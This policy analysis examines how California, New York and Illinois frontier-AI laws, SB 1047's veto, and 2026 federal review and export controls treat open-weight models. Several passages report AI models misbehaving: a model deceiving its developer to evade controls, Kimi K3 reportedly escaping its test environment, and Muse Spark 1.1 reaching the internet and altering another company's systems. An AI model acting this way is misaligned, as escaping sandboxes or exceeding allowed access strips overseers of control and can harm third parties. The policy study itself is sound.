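The startup funder Y Combinator warned that the shutdown and testing requirements could become a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said the required safety tests did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models because they would be liable for other people's misuse. Li thought students and academics would suffer most, since they depend on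 models that companies give away.

Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI sent a joint letter on 8 August (Mozilla, 2024). They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They asked for responsibility to depend on what each party can technically do. They also objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, a phrase the bill barely defined.

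The amendments a week later answered several of these complaints.

| Objection | Final text | Did the bill answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to switch off models that others had downloaded | The duty covered only copies the developer controlled | Yes |
| Company officers could face perjury charges over uncertain predictions (Andreessen Horowitz) | The penalty of perjury was gone, though other law on false statements still applied | Yes |
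| Anyone who modified a covered model would have duties (Andreessen Horowitz) | Duties began at 3×10^25 operations and $10 million | Yes; earlier versions did not put duties on small modifiers either |
| "Reasonable assurance" was too vague (Mozilla) | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law | Partly |
| Regulators could extend the bill to startups and researchers (Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz) | An agency had to update the computing thresholds yearly, but could not change the dollar minimums | Mostly |
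| Nobody had agreed on the safety tests (Meta, Lofgren) | Developers had to consider industry practice and official guidance | No |
| Developers would answer for what others did with their models (Lofgren, Li) | Only if the model caused or materially enabled the harm | Partly |

Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but still opposed the bill. After it passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) objected that regulators did not have to update the computing thresholds as AI proved safe. The final text did require yearly updates that reflected the science, but the thresholds did not have to rise.

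Developers' responsibility for derivatives was the stronger reason to expect fewer releases. Understanding AI pointed out that Meta could not stop people from removing a model's safeguards, so cautious lawyers might advise against releasing any model above the threshold. It was unclear whether Meta could defend itself by showing that its model prevented more cyberattacks than it enabled. The change to "reasonable care" probably helped that defense, because courts in negligence cases often weigh an activity's benefits against its risks, but no court had applied that standard to model weights.

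The bill also allowed only a limited defence based on marginal risk. An early version counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee thought this test would excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. The final bill replaced the test with narrower exclusions, including one for harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. A therefore could not use this exclusion by showing that a competitor had already published an equally large model containing the same dangerous information. A could still have argued that its own model had not materially enabled the harm, but the bill did not specify whether the competitor's model would support that argument.

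The final bill would not have banned open releases of covered models. A could have fine-tuned its model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and published the weights if the results showed no unreasonable risk. If the tests had shown that a cheap modification could make the model good at advising on weapons, A would have had to keep the weights private. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

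That answer is persuasive for a model that could help kill thousands of people. It is less persuasive for one that makes cyberattacks somewhat easier but also helps defenders, because the company would bear the liability while the public received most of the benefit. A company could reasonably withhold such a model even if releasing it would do more good than harm. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody knows how often that would have happened.

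### The case for the bill

Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in July. People harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary liability law. SB 1047 would have let only the Attorney General sue for safety violations, and only over the largest models. It would not have required a licence or government approval. The main companies had already promised to test their models for these dangers, and Wiener wanted that promise to survive a change of management or pressure from a competitor.

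Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than this suggested, because software contracts often prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. That is a fair point about customers, but people near an attacked power station have no contract with the model's developer. The firm's stronger argument was that the audits and the penalties tied to training costs were new.

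Supporters also had a reason to put the main duty on A, which has the money and staff to test the model and decides whether to publish weights that nobody can recall. C may not know how to test for biological risks, and someone who removes safeguards on purpose has no interest in testing for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes Wiener's aim as encouraging developers to reduce risk early without overburdening the open-model community. The bill would also have given that community one of nine seats on a new supervisory board, and it included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

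Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Academics were therefore divided, although critics such as Li often spoke for research as a whole.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill determined what to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which Newsom thought could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

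The veto message warns against holding back innovation but does not mention open source, model weights or derivatives. The campaign by open-source groups may have influenced the decision, but the message gives no evidence that it did.

Rules that addressed Newsom's two objections would affect open-weight developers in opposite ways. Regulating how people use a model would move responsibility towards the businesses that deploy it, as the AI Alliance had asked. Rules that also covered smaller dangerous models could apply to Developer B, which SB 1047 did not cover.

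Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and promised to work with the Legislature on another law. A year later he signed SB 53, which still requires developers to publish a safety protocol but drops the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

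## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers its main terms. All three laws make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but none prohibits the release of a dangerous model.

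### No exemption for open weights

None of the three laws exempts open-weight or open-source models or creates special duties for them. The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, mentions the "open-source community" once, in a list of groups that a state department must hear from before recommending changes to the definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do not mention open source.

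The laws still cover open releases. A developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", a description that fits an upload to Hugging Face better than a chatbot. The laws make an exception for sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, and Illinois extends this to research. Developer A, the large company, could therefore send its weights to a few outside testers without triggering the duties that come with deployment. It probably could not use the exception for a public release by arguing that the public will develop the model further, because that reading would leave the word "modification" with almost no meaning.

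An early draft of SB 53 replaced SB 1047's shutdown requirement with a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require this disclosure.

### Two tiers of developer

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

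| Duty | Frontier developers of any size | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | All three states | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | All three states |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | All three states |
| Protect employees who report dangers | California and Illinois | California and Illinois |
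| Publish a safety framework and follow it | None | All three states |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | None | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | None | All three states |
| Register with the state | None | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | None | Illinois |

Developer A has all of these duties because it has $2 billion in revenue and trained its model with 2×10^26 operations. Developer B, the startup, has none because its 3×10^25 operations are below the threshold. Any duties for Developer C, the volunteer who fine-tunes A's model, depend on whether A's computation counts toward C's total.

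Suppose B trains its next model with 2×10^26 operations while its revenue stays at $20 million. B becomes a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish the basic facts, and Lawfare notes that this duty applies even before a developer earns any revenue. B is not required to have a framework or publish a risk assessment. The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so B would face no fine under them even if it published nothing. California's Attorney General might try to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices instead.

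Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". The objection is especially strong for open weights, because after release the developer's size makes no difference to what other people can do with the model. Lawmakers accepted this gap to spare small companies the cost of compliance. The gap closes if a rich parent company controls the startup, because the parent counts as an affiliate. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that major investors might count too, but the statute defines affiliates by control, which a minority stake does not usually give.

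### Writing a framework for a model that others will control

A large developer's framework has to explain how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and reviews all of this before deployment. New York requires the explanation to be "in detail". *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that neither state requires any particular test. A therefore does not have to fine-tune its model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and A can foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals, so a framework that ignored this would be hard to defend.

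A can publish weights and comply, as long as its framework describes what it will do. If the framework relies on monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts, A would break its own rules by releasing the weights of a model that depends on those safeguards. It could write separate rules for open releases, or change the framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The laws require cybersecurity only for "unreleased model weights", so that duty ends for each model when A publishes its weights.

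The definition of catastrophic risk also limits a common defence of open releases, that similar information is already available. Developers can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer cannot exclude a risk from its assessment because a rival's open-weight model already provides the same instructions. This baseline is closer to Meta's, a world without frontier AI, than to the one OpenAI used when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

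None of this stops A from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, unless its framework rules that out. New York's original act would have stopped such a release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the act banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The March amendments removed this ban, which was the part of the act most likely to keep weights private.

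### Transparency reports on release day

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

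The laws allow developers to publish this information in a model card, where open-weight developers already put most of it. They must publish it on their own website, so a card posted only on Hugging Face may not be enough. In Illinois, large developers must also provide their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer can publish a longer evaluation later, as Meta promised to do for Muse Spark Open, but a large developer must publish its summaries before or with the weights.

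Developers also have to report on a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Out of Control raised the concern that A would have to update its report whenever a third party altered its weights, and proposed a sentence to rule this out. The final law does not include such a sentence, but the concern seems exaggerated because the duty falls on a developer that is deploying the modified version, and A does not deploy C's version. The report is also due before the release, and A could not meet that deadline for a release it did not know about.

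All frontier developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If A's tests showed that cheap fine-tuning could make its model give competent weapons advice, A could not advertise the model's refusals as reliable protection against that.

### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. California dropped them from SB 53 before it passed, and New York dropped them when it rewrote its law. Under the Illinois law, from 2028, a large developer must pay an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor needs experience with frontier model safety, can see unredacted documents, and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report,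 the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An open release does not make this duty harder, because the auditor examines A's conduct and records and does not have to find every copy of the model or certify that the model is safe. For example, if A promised in its framework to fine-tune each model before release, the auditor can check whether A did. The retention rule is a poor fit for open weights, because A must keep the full report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years", and A can't withdraw an open-weight model. A would therefore be wise to keep the report indefinitely.

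California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish such an employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the state's act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on the investigation of each report. For an open-weight developer, these protections matter most before release, because an engineer who knows that the company skipped a test can report it while the weights are still private.

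California's whistleblower protections leave out many people who work on open models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. A freelance tester or a volunteer contributor would have to rely on other laws. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

### When a stranger's copy causes harm

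A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". All three states use the same four kinds of incident, which are easier to define for closed models than for open ones.

| Kind of incident | How it applies after an open release |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals the weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured | Rarely, because a permissive licence authorises people to download and modify the weights |
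| A catastrophic risk comes true | Applies if the harm is large enough and the model materially contributed |
| Loss of control of a model leads to death or injury | Could apply to a downloaded copy, but the laws do not specify whose control counts |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Mostly before release, or on copies the developer still runs |

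A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The oversight condition excludes much hacking. If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

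Suppose instead that C removes the refusals from A's model, and a criminal leaves C's version running on its own until it has done $2 billion of damage to hospital networks. C probably has no duty to report this, because it used far too little computation to be a frontier developer. Whether A must report it depends on whether C's version still counts as one of "its" models.

A could argue that it neither made nor deployed the version that did the harm. The laws mention modified versions in the rules on transparency reports but not in the rules on incidents, which suggests that lawmakers were not considering them when they wrote the incident rules. Against this, nearly everything in C's file came from A's training. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers harm to which a developer's "deployment" of a model materially contributes, and A's release did contribute. This second argument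 seems better when the modification is as small as C's. It is weaker if a company has retrained the model so heavily that the retraining produced the dangerous ability.

A may also have trouble finding out about an incident. In California, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and in New York the 72 hours also start if it reaches a firm conclusion. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require a report to the police or another suitable authority. No deadline starts while A is unaware of the incident, and the laws do not require A to search for misuse of copies it does not run. However, a large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents.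 For open weights, a credible description might include an address where security researchers and cloud companies can send reports.

Governor Hochul addressed this problem in a memorandum when she signed the original RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memorandum. If an "unaffiliated third party" has modified a model, the developer's report on an incident with it "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". The memorandum refers to a report, "if any", so it leaves open whether the developer has to file one, but it suggests that Hochul thought such reports were possible.

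The March amendments do not contain that sentence. A court could consult the memorandum if it found the statute unclear. But A hardly needs it, because a report requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the developer was using the model internally. If A does not know who changed the weights or how, it can say so and amend the report later. New York's statute also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. Under that clause, A could blame C or the criminal, but it would still have to report.

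Members of the public can also file reports, so the hospital, C, or a researcher who recognised A's model could alert the state before A knew anything.

### Whose computation counts

C used 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. But the computation counted under the laws includes "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If C has to add A's operations, its total is slightly more than 2×10^26, which exceeds the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) both describe the count as cumulative, which could mean either that C includes A's operations or that it adds up only the stages of its own work.

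The case for counting only C's work starts with the definition of a frontier developer. California and New York define the term as someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. C has not used that much and does not intend to. *Out of Control* relied on this wording to conclude that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties. The Assembly committee's analysis supports that reading, since it describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary computing power. On this reading, the clause about fine-tuning still serves to stop a company that trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and adds another 5×10^25 of reinforcement learning from treating the two stages as separate models below the threshold.

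A reader commenting on the newsletter post asked why the original training run would not count toward the total for someone who fine-tunes a model. The text gives some support for counting it. The laws refer to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same developer made it. The definition of a frontier developer also refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which arguably include the rule for counting computation. Lawmakers knew how to exclude other people's computation, because the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 did so expressly, but SB 53 contains no similar sentence.

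Counting only the operations a developer runs itself also leaves a gap. Suppose a company takes B's model, which took 3×10^25 operations to train, and trains it further with another 8×10^25. The resulting model took 1.1×10^26 operations, enough for a frontier model, but neither company used 10^26, so nobody would have to publish a report on it.

Even so, the narrower reading is probably right in California and New York. Saying that C "has used" 2×10^26 operations stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Counting A's operations would also have a strange result, because any American company with annual sales above $500 million could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning A's model for a few hours. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 such companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. California's Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller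 companies behind the frontier", and it gave no sign of wanting to regulate retailers as AI laboratories.

Illinois law is less certain. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits the words about what the person has used. The natural reading is still that the person's own training must use that much computing power. But the wording would be less of an obstacle to a court that wanted to add A's operations.

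The answer matters little for C, because even on the broad reading it would only have to publish the basic facts and report incidents, with no fine for failing to do so. A bank that fine-tuned A's model would have far more to do on that reading, including publishing a framework and undergoing annual audits in Illinois, and it could be fined. The bank might not know that these duties applied to it, because none of the laws requires A to publish how much computation it used.

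As under the EU AI Act, a developer could distil a large model into a small one that falls below the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's original act covered a distilled model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation. The rewritten act has no such rule, and neither do California's and Illinois's laws.

### Universities and foreign developers

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along with the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project. The exemption would not protect a university in another state or an independent institute such as Ai2. California and Illinois have no academic exemption. Lacking an exemption has made little practical difference so far, because universities don't have the computing power to use 10^26 operations to train a model. It would matter much more if academics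 who fine-tuned A's model had to count A's operations.

The laws also cover foreign developers. They apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm says only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer if one of its Qwen models exceeded that threshold.

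New York's act covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A closed developer could try to avoid the act by refusing customers in New York, but an open-weight developer cannot, because its model operates in the state as soon as anyone runs a copy there.

A state may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company. It can put pressure on a Chinese developer that sells access to American customers, but it has little leverage over one that only uploads files. An American cloud company that runs the Chinese model does not take on the developer's duties, because it did not train the model. If the developer ignores the law, Americans can use the model even though no one has published a framework for it.

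### Start dates and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
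| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. In Illinois, registration and whistleblower protections start in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute gives no later date for transparency and incident reports, so those duties also appear to start in 2027.

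The fines are small for a company like A. A $1 million fine would be 0.05% of its revenue. The maximum would be about $60 million under the EU AI Act, and would have been about $20 million for a first violation under SB 1047. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company that sells its models as safe. None of the three laws expressly lets the state's Attorney General ask a court to block a release, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

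New York and Illinois can also charge a large frontier developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. Only large frontier developers have to register, so a business that merely runs A's downloaded model on its own computers should have nothing to file. The penalty clause is loosely worded, however, and read alone might seem to cover that business, because it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines.

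### How the states could extend the rules

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Recommending that the law state plainly whose computation counts would help with both, though the Legislature would have to pass any change.

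Without waiting for lawmakers, New York's new office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. It could therefore specify when a developer must report harm from a modified copy of its model, and what the developer must do to find out more about the harm.

The larger question for open weights is whether the states will regulate models behind the frontier. SB 53 states that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require another law. Many open-weight models are in one of these groups. If California lowered its threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations, the law would cover Developer B's current model. B would still have only the basic duties, with no fines, unless lawmakers also changed the revenue test.

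## The White House review of 2026 and export controls

The US has no federal law like those of California, New York and Illinois, but since June 2026 the federal government has asked some developers to show it their models before release. According to press reports, it does not ask this of companies that publish open weights. That summer, officials considered sanctions and export controls against Chinese open-weight models. Their plans started a public dispute over whether a government should, or could, restrict a file that anyone can copy.

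### What the June order asks for

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cyberattacks (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

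The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no computing threshold, so a small model with exceptional hacking ability could qualify. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for missing such models. The test is classified, so developers cannot work out for themselves whether their models qualify.

Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered;
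- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come before a public release. If a developer gave its partners another month, the public could wait two months for the model. Trump was wary of such delays. PBS reported that in May he had cancelled a signing event for an earlier version of the order, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

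The order does not mention open weights, but it rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing a model.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

A developer can decline to take part without breaking the law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", but notes that it sets up substantial procedures, including the NSA's tests and a review period before release.

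Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave developers a reason to cooperate by telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes the controls as the first export controls the government had put on a frontier model itself instead of the chips that run it.

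The department acted under export law, so the episode does not prove that developers who refuse a review will be punished. But other developers had seen how quickly the government could take a closed model off the market. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework.

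Against an open-weight developer, the same threat would work only before the upload.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Officials had looked for ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists as options sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host the models. Just Security adds a ban on the models in government systems and a declaration of national emergency that would restrict commercial transactions. In June 2026, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and many other companies to the Entity List, an export blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with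 Beijing.

According to Sharma (2026), *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The argument became public on 20 July, when Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the new model had revived efforts to impose a de facto ban.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, that is, of training Kimi K3 on their answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Uren (2026) quotes both officials in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, but also reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain how well Kimi K3 performed.

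On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter, which does not mention China, also asks policymakers to separate ordinary distillation, a common research method, from unlawful copying.

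OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined over the following weekend. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic had not signed.

### Anthropic's proposals

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, in which case it would not matter whether anyone published the weights.

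Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worried that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions before a model's release, and acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

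Critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mishcon de Reya found the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

Anthropic's statement does not support the charge that it wanted a ban. But its proposals would help it commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its cheapest competitors, and a common safety test would be harder for open-weight developers to pass. That may be the right result if the danger is real, and Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its argument wrong.

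The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers. Hugging Face distributes the model files, and many startups build on cheap Chinese models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, writes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta had begun selling access to its closed Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier. OpenAI and Google had more to lose from open competition, but the letter did not commit them to publishing anything. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. If true, this would make some of the public support look insincere.

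### The August framework and its exemption

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and its staff discussed it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still secret. Outsiders therefore know about the exemption only from people who spoke anonymously to reporters.

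Ramkumar's sources said the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and exempts open models from American companies. Three people gave Politico a similar account, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to. The sources also warned that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

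Under the framework as reported, the government asks nothing of Developer A when it publishes its weights, however good the model is at hacking. If A kept the same model closed, the government would expect to test it before release. Developer B (the startup) and Developer C (the volunteer) are also outside the review.

This exemption makes a difference only when an open model reaches the capability threshold. A review would be most useful then, because nobody could withdraw the model after its release. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that open models are behind the best closed ones, so the government has already seen similar abilities. As long as that is true, the threshold excludes open models anyway. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says that open-weight models may have to undergo review later if their abilities jump. That would close the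 gap, but the report cites only unnamed sources.

Chinese models are outside the framework for a different reason, because it depends on cooperation with American developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese developers can still face sanctions, and CAISI can still test their models by arrangement, as it did with Kimi K3 before the weights came out.

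The main change since August is that anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking. Less than five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, the Commerce Department tried to keep Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals.

### The case against the exemption

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees with the letter that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that whatever justifies reviewing closed models also justifies reviewing open ones. Open models can also behave dangerously on their own. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

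MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained access to the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from review on the grounds that anyone will be able to download it. The example is a strong argument that the rule should cover open-weight models, although the framework might not have required Meta to submit even a closed model.

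Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, though its developer can then cut off those users. A better answer is that the review measures hacking ability, which testers can measure with the model's refusals removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The result stays valid after release and gives banks and hospitals time to prepare.

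MacCarthy also wants compliance with American safety rules to be a condition of access to the US market for both foreign and domestic models. MacCarthy thinks exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate. The proposal depends on whether the government can enforce a ban on models that fail to comply.

### How export controls treat model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. Sending a controlled item abroad requires a licence, and giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also require one.

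The regulations generally do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Posting on a public website counts as publishing. If Developer A uploads its weights under the MIT licence, people abroad can download them without an export licence, and C can publish a modified copy. It is less clear whether weights count as published if their licence limits redistribution.

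Oddly, export controls could apply to a cautious developer that gives its weights only to approved researchers, some of them abroad, because it has not published them. The controls generally do not apply if it gives the weights to everyone.

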